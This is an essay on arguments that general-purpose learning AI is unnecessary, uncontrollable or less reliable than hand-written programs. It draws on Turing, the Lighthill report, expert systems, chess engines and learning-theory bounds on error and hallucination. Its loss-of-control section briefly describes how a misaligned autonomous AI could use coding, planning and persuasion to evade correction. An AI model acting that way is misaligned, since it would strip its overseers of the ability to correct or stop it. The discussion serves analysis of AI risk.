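# Arguments that general-purpose learning machines are unnecessary, unsafe or less reliable than hand-programmed systems

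## The three arguments and the distinctions they rest on

A general-purpose learning machine is a computer system that learns its behaviour from data or trial and error and that people can use for almost any task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. They learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it, and a single model can then translate, write code, summarise a contract or answer a medical question.

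Critics make three main objections to building general-purpose learning machines. Some argue that narrower tools can deliver the same benefits. Others fear that people will lose control of systems with such wide abilities. The third objection is that anything that learns from examples will sometimes be wrong, so a program that engineers wrote line by line may be the better choice where mistakes have serious consequences. People often confuse these objections because the most prominent current systems both learn and perform many tasks. We can distinguish the objections by asking separately how a system came to behave as it does and how many tasks people can use it for.

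### Written or learned, narrow or general

A hand-programmed system follows rules or equations that people wrote. In a learned system, an algorithm has fitted the behaviour to data or to the results of trial and error. The distinction is slightly blurred because people also write the algorithm that does the fitting. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the apparent paradox that a learning machine's rules change even though they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only temporary, less ambitious rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay fixed. In a present-day neural network, the design and the training procedure stay fixed while training adjusts the weights, which are numbers, often billions of them.

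Breadth is a separate matter. Outside users can put a narrow system to only one or a few tasks, however complex it is inside, while they can put a general-purpose system to a wide and open-ended range of tasks. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) define generality similarly in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, by the number of tasks that external users can ask a system to perform. A recommendation system with trillions of parameters still counts as specialised if it supplies only recommendations. They admit that the definition is not fully rigorous. Tasks are hard to count, because a language model that translates messages on a social network can be described as doing "social media", translation or next-word prediction, depending on how finely one divides the work.

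Breadth also comes in degrees, so "narrow" and "general" are best read as the two ends of a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, contrasts a scheme by Morris and colleagues that has only those two levels with the five levels preferred by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

All four combinations of origin and breadth exist:

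- Railway signalling logic is hand-programmed and narrow. Engineers write rules that keep a signal at red while the route behind it conflicts with another train's route, and the system does nothing else.
- AlphaFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, is learned and narrow.
- An operating system such as Linux is hand-programmed and general, since it will run a payroll, a game or a weather simulation.
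- A large language model is learned and general.

The operating system is an imperfect example of a general hand-programmed system, because it runs other people's programs and performs few of their tasks itself, whereas a language model takes on a new task when someone describes it in ordinary words. Still, the example shows that machines were general-purpose before they could learn. Turing pointed out in 1950 that, speed aside, one digital computer can do the work of all the special machines engineers might otherwise design, if it is suitably programmed for each case.

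A narrow system need not be hand-programmed, and some of the firmest advocates of specialisation warn against treating the two as the same. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept that methods which exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they still expect the system to benefit from working only on proteins. Their model example of a specialist, AlphaFold, is a learned system. A specialised model is a learned model that developers have trained, or trained further, for one field such as medicine. It is not always narrow, because a specialised model that began as a large language model may still answer questions about almost anything.

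### Autonomy as a third property

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Autonomy is the degree to which it does so without a person directing or approving each step. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older usage from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. That usage makes autonomy depend partly on learning, so an autopilot that follows only rules written by engineers would have little autonomy, even if it flies for hours without the pilot touching the controls. For the arguments against general-purpose learning machines, the relevant sense is independence from step-by-step direction.

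In that sense, autonomy can vary while a system's other properties stay the same. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses experimental scenarios that vary an AI system's autonomy but keep its effectiveness, its generality and the complexity of its goals fixed. A language model that answers one question and stops has great breadth but little autonomy. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but would count a system that searched for papers, filtered them and summarised the findings in response to a single request. Both can use the same model, but the agentic system adds software that feeds the model's output back as its next input and connects it to tools.

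### The argument from sufficiency

Set out as premises, the case that narrow tools are enough runs as follows.

1. The benefits that people want from AI come from tasks that they can name in advance.
2. For each of these tasks, developers can build a narrow system that performs it as well as a general-purpose system would, or well enough.
3. Where a job spans several tasks, people can join narrow systems together without thereby creating a general-purpose one.
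4. General-purpose systems bring costs or dangers that narrow systems do not.
5. Therefore general-purpose systems are unnecessary, and people should build narrow ones instead.

Goldfeder et al. and El-Mhamdi et al. make versions of this argument today. The first three premises are enough to support the claim that general-purpose systems are unnecessary, but the advice to build something else also requires the fourth, because an unnecessary system could still be harmless.

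The premise about joining narrow systems seems to me the least secure, or at least the least examined. Goldfeder and colleagues want to combine specialists into larger systems with engineered coordination, and they observe that some large models already route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. But if generality is the number of tasks that users can request, a thousand specialists behind one interface form a general-purpose system. Advocates of narrow systems have to decide whether they object to any system that offers many tasks or only to a single learner that performs them all.

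Controlled comparisons, in which a narrow and a general system attempt the same task, provide direct evidence about the second premise. Their results apply only to the tasks and models compared, and the models change fast. The historical record provides evidence about the first premise, because it shows how well people have predicted what they would want computers to do. Neither kind of evidence settles whether an added risk is worth an added benefit, which is partly a question of values.

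### The argument from loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Turing himself remarked in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among those who press the argument now. In outline:

1. A system that has wide abilities and acts autonomously can reach a goal by many routes, including routes that its operators have not foreseen.
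2. Developers cannot yet make sure that the goal a learned system pursues is the one they intended, in every situation it will meet.
3. Where the two differ, some of the system's abilities, such as writing software, planning and persuading people, also help it to evade correction.
4. Narrow systems lack that combination of abilities.
5. The harm from a failure of correction could outweigh what generality has to offer.
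6. Therefore people should not build autonomous general-purpose systems until developers can make sure of their goals.

The second premise involves learning, but the proposed remedy is a narrower system, which may well be learned too. Hand-programming would not remove the difficulty by itself either, because a badly written goal can go wrong just as a badly learned one can. In his 1947 lecture on computing machines, Turing warned that a machine interprets its instructions without any sense of humour or proportion, so trouble follows unless people say exactly what they mean.

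This argument depends heavily on autonomy, which is the easiest part to overlook. Someone could accept every premise and still see little danger in a broad system that only answers questions, or conclude that the remedy is to restrict what such systems may do unattended. The opposite worry is that other people can easily turn a question-answering model into an agent with a few hundred lines of code.

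Theoretical work can show that, under certain assumptions about how a system makes choices, evading correction would serve a wide range of goals. Tests and incident reports can establish that existing agents exceed their instructions, and under what conditions. But a test designed to provoke misbehaviour does not show how often it occurs in ordinary use, and incidents with today's systems may not predict how stronger ones will behave. Surveys of experts record what informed people believe about the size of the risk, which is useful when no one can measure it directly.

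### The argument from error

The third argument needs four more terms. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or network meets its specification for every permitted input. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require over a stated period or number of uses. An unfamiliar input is one unlike the inputs that developers trained the system on or designed it to handle.

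1. A learned system takes its behaviour from a finite number of examples or trials.
2. Finite experience does not fix the right behaviour for every possible input, so a learned system will err on some, and most of all on unfamiliar ones.
3. For certain uses, people can write a specification that captures what they need, and can write a program that meets it.
4. They can then check that program, sometimes by formal verification, more thoroughly than they can check a learned system.
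5. In some of those uses an error costs so much that reliability matters more than breadth or average performance.
6. Therefore in those uses a hand-programmed system is preferable.

The conclusion does not follow from the second premise alone. "Will sometimes err" means only that the chance of error is above zero, and reliability depends on how large that chance is. If each use fails independently with probability p, the reliability over n uses is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in a million uses has about a 99.9 per cent chance of completing a thousand uses without failure. For a system that fails once in a thousand uses, the chance is about 37 per cent. If the first system is learned and the second is hand-programmed with an undiscovered bug, the learned one is far more reliable, although nobody can prove that it never errs.

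Among current writers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They complain that learned systems do not lend themselves to specifications like the type systems of modern programming languages, which are rules that let a computer reject certain faulty programs before they run. They attribute the frequency of false statements by language models to that lack. But they also supply the main objection to the third premise. Translation, email drafting and content recommendation are extremely hard to specify, partly because a full description might exceed a million lines of code and partly because people disagree about what the right output is. For tasks like these, there may be no hand-programmed alternative.

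Goldfeder and colleagues make a related complaint about language models, whose errors they expect to compound as the output grows longer. As a remedy, they favour a different learned design that predicts compact descriptions of the world's state. So a critic can think current models' errors are serious without concluding that hand-programming is better.

Theorems can show whether error is unavoidable under stated assumptions about the data and the task. Measuring the size of the error requires tests that give learned and hand-programmed systems the same inputs, together with field records of failures per hour or per mile. Work on proof and testing shows how much assurance is possible for each kind of system. What standards bodies and regulators accept shows how much assurance they think a railway or an aircraft needs, though their rules may lag behind the technology.

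### Where each argument bites

The arguments from sufficiency and from loss of control compare narrow systems with general ones. The argument from error compares learned systems with hand-programmed ones. A narrow learned system can therefore be the remedy in the first two arguments and the problem in the third.

| System | Sufficiency | Loss of control | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling logic | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |
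| Protein-structure model | does not apply | hardly applies | applies |
| Operating system | applies in the letter | hardly applies: no goal of its own | does not apply |
| Language model answering questions | applies | applies in part | applies |
| Language model running as an agent | applies | applies | applies |

A protein-structure model is what advocates of specialisation recommend, and it cannot resist the people who run it. But it can predict a wrong shape, especially for a protein unlike those in its training data, and its narrowness gives someone who rejects learned systems for their errors no reason to exempt it. The operating system is nearly the opposite case. People wrote its rules and can inspect them, so the objection to learning does not apply to it, but a strict opponent of breadth would have to explain why it is acceptable. A system can still be unsafe when an objection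 "does not apply" to it, because a signalling engineer, for example, can write a wrong rule.

### Turing on learning and error

Turing (1947) gave a famous early version of the argument from error but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was answering an objection from mathematical logic, in a talk about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was helping to design at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

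Theorems show that for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The objection is that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing replied that the machine could be made to give occasional wrong answers instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people excuse those mistakes and let them try again. He asked for "fair play" for the machine, and added that the theorems don't establish how much intelligence a machine can show if it isn't expected to be infallible.

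That reasoning does not depend on learning. The theorems apply equally to a machine whose instructions a person wrote and to one that altered its own. They rule out a machine that gives the right answer to every question of certain very general kinds, though a machine can always answer correctly for a suitably restricted class of formulae. A page earlier in the lecture, Turing says that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience", but he does not derive the fallibility from learning.

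Turing made the link to learning in his 1950 paper, where he distinguished two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Errors of conclusion arise only when people attach a meaning to the output, as when a machine that is working properly prints a false equation. A machine that generalises from particular observations must be expected to make some errors of conclusion. A hand-programmed system can also make them if its programmer made a mistake, so the distinction does not by itself favour either side.

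Near the end of the paper he wrote that learnt processes "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result", because if they did they could not be unlearnt. This brief argument best fits a machine that keeps learning, but many present systems stop changing once training ends. For those systems, his remark about inference from observations gives a better reason to expect error, and later theory made that reason precise.

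Turing thought that a machine could not be intelligent without being fallible, and that intelligence was worth the errors. He wanted machines to learn because programming them entirely by hand would take too long. He supposed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need a program of about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits a day. He estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. He proposed instead to write a simple program modelled on a child's mind and to educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he conceded that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

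## The historical record: the Lighthill report, expert systems and the move to learning

Turing's proposal to educate a simple machine had mostly not been carried out when the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked James Lighthill whether research on artificial intelligence deserved its funding. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, and he had never worked on artificial intelligence. He read and corresponded for two months, and the Council published his survey in 1973 with replies from other scientists.

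Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular jobs such as reading typed characters, translating or assembling products. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system. Category B stood for both the "bridge" between the other two and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant a device or program that imitates some human abilities without doing a useful job, such as one that plays chess or stacks imaginary blocks. He thought that A belonged with control engineering and C with biology, so the case for a single field of artificial intelligence depended on B. He judged that B was failing. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Donald Michie, who led the research at Edinburgh, had drawn a nearly identical map of the field in the mid-1960s, with a question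 mark on the bridge.

Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that reasons from a store of facts has to try them in combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. Ten facts form 1,024 possible subsets, and thirty form more than a billion. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so the next four moves (two by each side) can go about 1.5 million ways, and the next eight can go more than two trillion ways. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search only about two moves further in the same time, unless it can ignore most of the possibilities.

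The programs that Lighthill thought successful relied on knowledge that people had supplied. Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, worked because its builders had studied in detail how chemical structures affect those readings. Chess programs used an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position, into which programmers had put their own understanding of chess. General problem-solving programs had always performed poorly. Lighthill reported a general view that, before the end of the twentieth century, nobody would build highly general systems that could learn to find their way through a large body of knowledge.

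He also compared the field with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. Smith's Aviation had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft and convinced the British certifying board that the system's failure rate was below one in ten million.

So Lighthill made two claims: that programs do better when they keep to one subject, and that people have to provide the knowledge. Later events showed that these claims need not go together. His survey also bears on the first premise of the argument from sufficiency, that people can name in advance the tasks they want done. His list of aims for advanced automation includes speech recognition, translation, retrieving information and proving theorems, all of which people now use computers for, but it omits writing software, a major use of today's language models. He was much worse at judging which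 tasks were feasible, and thought that machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach".

### The debate and McCarthy's reply

The BBC televised a debate about the report, held at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), an archive page at the University of Edinburgh, dates it to June 1973 and lists the speakers besides Lighthill as Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy defined artificial intelligence as the study of intellectual mechanisms, independent of their uses and of how brains carry them out. He compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would rather do genetics on elephants.

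In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled an exchange with Lighthill that the BBC cut from its broadcast. McCarthy had pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an authority on fluids, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy regretted the cut because the exchange would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

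In his written reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy complained that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific work. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead in its own right. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it.

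His answer about automatic landing matters more for the choice between hand-programmed and learned systems. The landing system had radio signals that fixed the aircraft's position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. The same methods would not work on an unmarked dirt strip with cows and potholes. The low failure rate that impressed Lighthill therefore depended as much on the controlled surroundings as on the program. This is a good argument against hand-programming everything, but Lighthill's point still holds for jobs where engineers can control the surroundings.

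McCarthy also complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining the mechanism, and that inventors of general reasoning schemes had made predictions that failed. He and Lighthill held similar views on where a machine's knowledge would come from. McCarthy said that most researchers expected to need better ways of representing knowledge before machines could acquire much of it themselves, so people would have to write it in until then.

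### The effect on funding

Historians disagree about how much harm the report did. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, calls its impact "seismic" and says that funding for basic research in Britain dried up quickly. Thomas Haigh doubts that it set off a wider collapse. In his Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), he points out that in 1973 the United States Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose, which would have hurt the leading American laboratories even without the report. Membership in the main American society for artificial intelligence rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

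These accounts are compatible, because membership of an American society is weak evidence about British grants. McCarthy thought in 1990 that the report had done little damage outside Britain. The report was also not wholly independent. Agar shows that the Council gave Lighthill some initial direction, and Haigh goes further, saying that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

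Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, concluded that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong, but objected that a forecast that affects funding can help to make itself true. The thin results of British work on general methods in the 1970s are therefore weak evidence against those methods. The American experience is better evidence because research continued there, and it also led researchers away from general reasoning and towards knowledge that people wrote down.

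### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, mostly of the form "if these findings hold, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, applies them. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the five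 Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for the student.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was small, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 against 50. It covered every treatable infection, but so did three of the five Stanford specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients. Yu and colleagues wrote that the data showed the program's reliability, but ten cases are too few to show that. A system that missed the infection in a quarter of such cases would still have about a one in eighteen chance of missing none in ten. They acknowledged the small number and cited tests on several hundred other cases, but gave no error rate for them.

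MYCIN's hand-written rules could also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), McCarthy wrote that when someone entered a case of cholera, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then. MYCIN had no rule about keeping the patient alive in the meantime. A learned system could make a similar mistake, but MYCIN made this one even though people had written every rule and could read them all.

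XCON, the best-known commercial expert system, had a more clearly defined task. The computer maker DEC used it to turn customers' orders into complete lists of compatible parts. Haigh describes it in a later column for the same magazine, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules.

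Most of the work was getting the rules out of people. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each wrong answer back to the rules that produced it, and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led much of this work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules would match a skilled professional, but he also called acquiring knowledge a bottleneck. Experts often cannot say how they reach a judgement, and may give a textbook rule that they do not follow themselves. Once a system has many rules, correcting one case can spoil the answer in another. Products also changed, so more interviews were needed to keep the rules current. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts found that they needed new experts to maintain it, and the market collapsed at the end of the 1980s.

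Hand-programming still worked for other kinds of software. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store business records in linked tables. Both began as ambitious research and reached the market at about the same time, but relational databases, which people also programmed by hand, became a standard part of corporate computing. I think the difference is that a database's designers can say exactly what a correct answer to a query is, whereas a knowledge engineer had to find out what counted as correct by questioning someone who might not know.

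### Cyc and generality by hand

Most expert systems were narrow, as Lighthill had advised. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the early 1980s at an American industrial consortium, was an attempt to build a general system by the same manual method. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that a reader needs to understand an encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 years of one person's work, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

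The project outlasted the consortium, and a private company took it over in the mid-1990s. The collection grew to about 30 million rules, but the project did not produce a system that could keep learning by reading on its own. Haigh suggests that this was partly because it was impossible to maintain a single consistent body of knowledge. People describe the world differently for different purposes, and a rule such as "birds fly" needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds in cages.

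Cyc had decades and a very large number of rules, so it is about as serious a trial as hand-written general systems have received, though one project cannot prove that nobody could build one. It is also a reason to doubt that opponents of learning could get the breadth of a language model by programming its behaviour by hand.

### Chess

Lighthill recommended chess as a test of his view against that of the enthusiasts. The best programs of 1972 played like strong club amateurs, and he credited most of their modest success to the people who had written their evaluation functions. McCarthy had bet £250 that a program would do better by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the leading program that year. McCarthy also doubted that better searching alone would produce a master-level program.

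In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) described a machine with special chips that examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, such as the safety of a king or a rook's control of an open file, and the team set most of their weights by hand. Deep Blue combined very large searches with a great deal of human chess knowledge, and we cannot tell from its victory which mattered more.

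AlphaZero, from the Google company DeepMind, started with only the rules and no human knowledge of strategy. It played millions of games against itself and trained a neural network to predict good moves and the likely winner. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish 8, a leading program with a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57.45 per cent, which is equivalent to a lead of about 52 points on the Elo rating scale. It examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, so its learned evaluation made up for a thousandfold disadvantage in search. However, the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, which makes it hard to call the conditions equal.

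Two versions of Stockfish provide a cleaner comparison. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, kept the hand-written search but added a small neural network to score positions. The developers reported that it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11 (a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed). They kept the old scoring formula for some positions until version 16.1, released in February 2024.

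However, the first of these networks depended on human knowledge, because it learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching with the hand-written evaluation that the network later replaced. People also still write the rules that decide which lines to search, though they test each change over thousands of games.

All of these programs are narrow. AlphaZero's training method also worked for Go and shogi, but the developers trained a separate network for each game. Learning replaced hand-written judgement in chess without any move to a general-purpose system. Elo ratings also don't measure rare failures. They average over many games, so an engine could misjudge one unusual kind of position every time and its rating would hardly change.

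### Machine translation

Machine translation followed a similar path, though its results were measured less exactly. Lighthill called it the field's most notorious disappointment, citing a 1966 American review that found little to show for enormous spending. By 1990 his assessment looked too gloomy. Lam reported that Systran, which relied on large hand-built dictionaries, was producing usable drafts of European Commission documents, though people had to edit them. Lam also reported that it once translated "satellite channel" as *Manche de satellite*, using the French name for the English Channel.

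Google used Systran for most languages until 2007, then replaced it with statistical models fitted to existing translations. In 2016 it introduced a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that the network reduced errors by an average of 60 per cent compared with the statistical system, in human ratings of isolated simple sentences. Both systems were learned, so the comparison does not show how much learning gained over rules. The average also does not show how serious the remaining errors are, and a missing "not" in a fluent sentence is harder for a reader to catch than Systran's "sea channel".

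### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of methods that improve as computing power becomes cheaper. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because the successful approach uses so little of what researchers know.

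Sutton uses "general methods" to mean techniques that work across many subjects, not that each finished system must perform many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues can therefore accept his lesson and still recommend specialized systems.

His account explains why Lighthill's forecast held for the rest of the century and then failed. Lighthill was right that general methods could not cope with large problems on the computers of 1972, and he refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. The combinatorial explosion remained, but cheaper computing made it possible to train networks that guide a search so that it skips most of the possibilities, as people's heuristics had done before.

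Chess fits Sutton's lesson less neatly. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over human knowledge, yet it carried thousands of hand-made features. The current Stockfish supports him on evaluation, but its search still uses many methods that people devised for finding a good move. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) made a related objection in *A Better Lesson*. People had designed the structure of the successful image-recognition networks so that an object would count as the same wherever it appeared in the picture. Human knowledge had moved from the rules into the design. I therefore think Sutton's lesson is a good guide to where a system's knowledge should come from, but it gives little reason to expect that designers will have nothing left to contribute.

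The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Chess and Go have exact rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. Speech and translation have huge stores of recordings and texts with the right answers attached. These subjects favour learning, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work on a task with few examples, where mistakes have serious consequences. Successful hand-programmed systems also tend to be left out of the comparison because people stop calling them artificial intelligence. Automatic landing and the relational database both did what their builders intended, but they are rarely listed among the successes of hand-written knowledge.

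The result of counting famous cases also depends on when the count is made. Haigh notes that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, on the ground that no attempt had succeeded. Someone collecting famous cases that year would have found Dendral, MYCIN and XCON for hand-programmed systems and very little for learning. The evidence since then is much stronger and comes from many more subjects, but nearly all of it measures average performance. Smith's Aviation had to demonstrate a failure rate, which is a different kind of measurement and one that nobody needs to make for a program to become world champion.

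## Theorems on why learned systems make errors

Turing expected a machine that generalises from observations to reach some false conclusions, but he gave no way to calculate how often. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can infer from examples, now provides ways to calculate this under stated assumptions. It distinguishes errors due to chance in the world, errors due to too few examples, and errors on inputs unlike the training data. Writing a program by hand removes only some of these errors, so whether they are a reason to prefer hand-written programs depends on the kind of error.

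### Noise, scarce examples and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a doctor knows only one blood reading for each patient, and 20 per cent of patients with a certain reading have a disease. The best rule for that reading is to answer "no disease", which is wrong for one patient in five. More records would only confirm the 20 per cent. In general, if η(x) is the probability of one of two outcomes given the input x, the best possible predictor errs on that input with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error. If half the patients have the ambiguous reading and the other half have a reading that shows for certain whether they have the disease, the Bayes error is 10 per cent. A hand-written rule has the same 10 per cent minimum, which only a better measurement can lower.

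More data reduces the errors that come from scarce examples. When there are few examples, many rules fit all of them but give different outputs for other inputs. The learner needs some assumption to choose among these rules, because no learning method beats another on unseen inputs when we average performance over all possible rules (the no-free-lunch theorem).

Errors on unfamiliar inputs are harder to analyse, because most of the theory assumes that training examples and later inputs come from the same source. A learned rule that fails only on one rare kind of input, a thousandth of the total, has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If that kind becomes half of all inputs, the error rate rises to 50 per cent, although the rule has not changed. A hand-written rule can fail in this way too, as MYCIN did with cholera.

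### How many examples are enough

For scarce examples there is a standard guarantee, and its proof takes only a few lines. A learner has a finite set H of candidate rules and picks any rule that agrees with all m training examples. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). If we require that chance to be no larger than δ and solve for m, we get:

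m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the learner's rule has an error rate of at most ε unless the sample is misleading, which happens with probability at most δ.

If there are 2^100 candidates, the number that 100 binary digits can describe, and δ is one in a million, then ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 13.8, for a total of about 83.1. An error rate of one in a thousand then requires about 83,000 examples, and one in a billion requires about 83 billion. Doubling the number of candidates adds fewer than 700 examples to the 83,000, while halving the permitted error rate doubles the number required.

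The guarantee makes strong assumptions: the examples are independent and come from the same source as later inputs, their labels are correct, the set of candidates was fixed in advance, and one of the candidates is perfect. If no candidate is perfect, the usual replacement formula has ε² in the denominator. Measuring every candidate's error rate to within 0.001 then takes about 42 million examples, where 83,000 were enough before. The original formula gives a sufficient number of examples, so a learner with fewer may still do well. A neural network with a billion weights of 16 binary digits each has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, for which that formula gives about 11 trillion examples at an error rate of one in a thousand. Networks of that size often learn a task from far fewer, so the number of settings is a poor guide to how well they will do.

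The term ln(1/δ)/ε has nothing to do with learning. It remains when |H| is 1, as when an engineer has already written one program and wants to check it by running it on random inputs. The engineer needs about 13.8 billion tests without a failure to establish, with the same confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a billion. Choosing among 2^100 rules takes six times as many examples. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from demanding extreme reliability, and a programmer can avoid it only with some reason other than tests to believe that the program is right.

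### Facts that appear only once

Language models need a different analysis because they generate statements instead of sorting inputs into classes. A plausible falsehood from such a model is called a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum rate of hallucination under deliberately favourable conditions. They assumed that the training documents are independent, contain no falsehoods and state at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody can work them out from other documents. One example in the paper is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday.

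The proof uses a method that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. The share of future observations that will be of new kinds roughly equals the share of the present sample made up of kinds seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen most species on their list only once can therefore expect to find more new species than one who has seen every species many times.

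The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance. Kalai and Vempala applied the idea to the pieces of information in a model's output. The model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives them match how often such information occurs in real text. If a fifth of the facts in new documents are absent from the training data, a calibrated model has to give about a fifth of its probability to statements that are not in that data. Nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods, because the training data cannot show which unseen statements are true, and plausible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones.

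In the simplest version, the following holds with probability of at least 99 per cent for n training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

This version also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. For a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

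Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because developers can train a model further so that it hallucinates less, though it will then be less well calibrated. They also found no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about published articles, whose titles usually appear in many places. Yet invented references are among the most notorious errors of language models, so they must have some other cause, such as the network's limited capacity.

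Later work has tested and narrowed the result. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. When they made a model overconfident about facts it had learned well, it hallucinated less, which is consistent with the theorem. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of the bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and derives new lower bounds to complement it.

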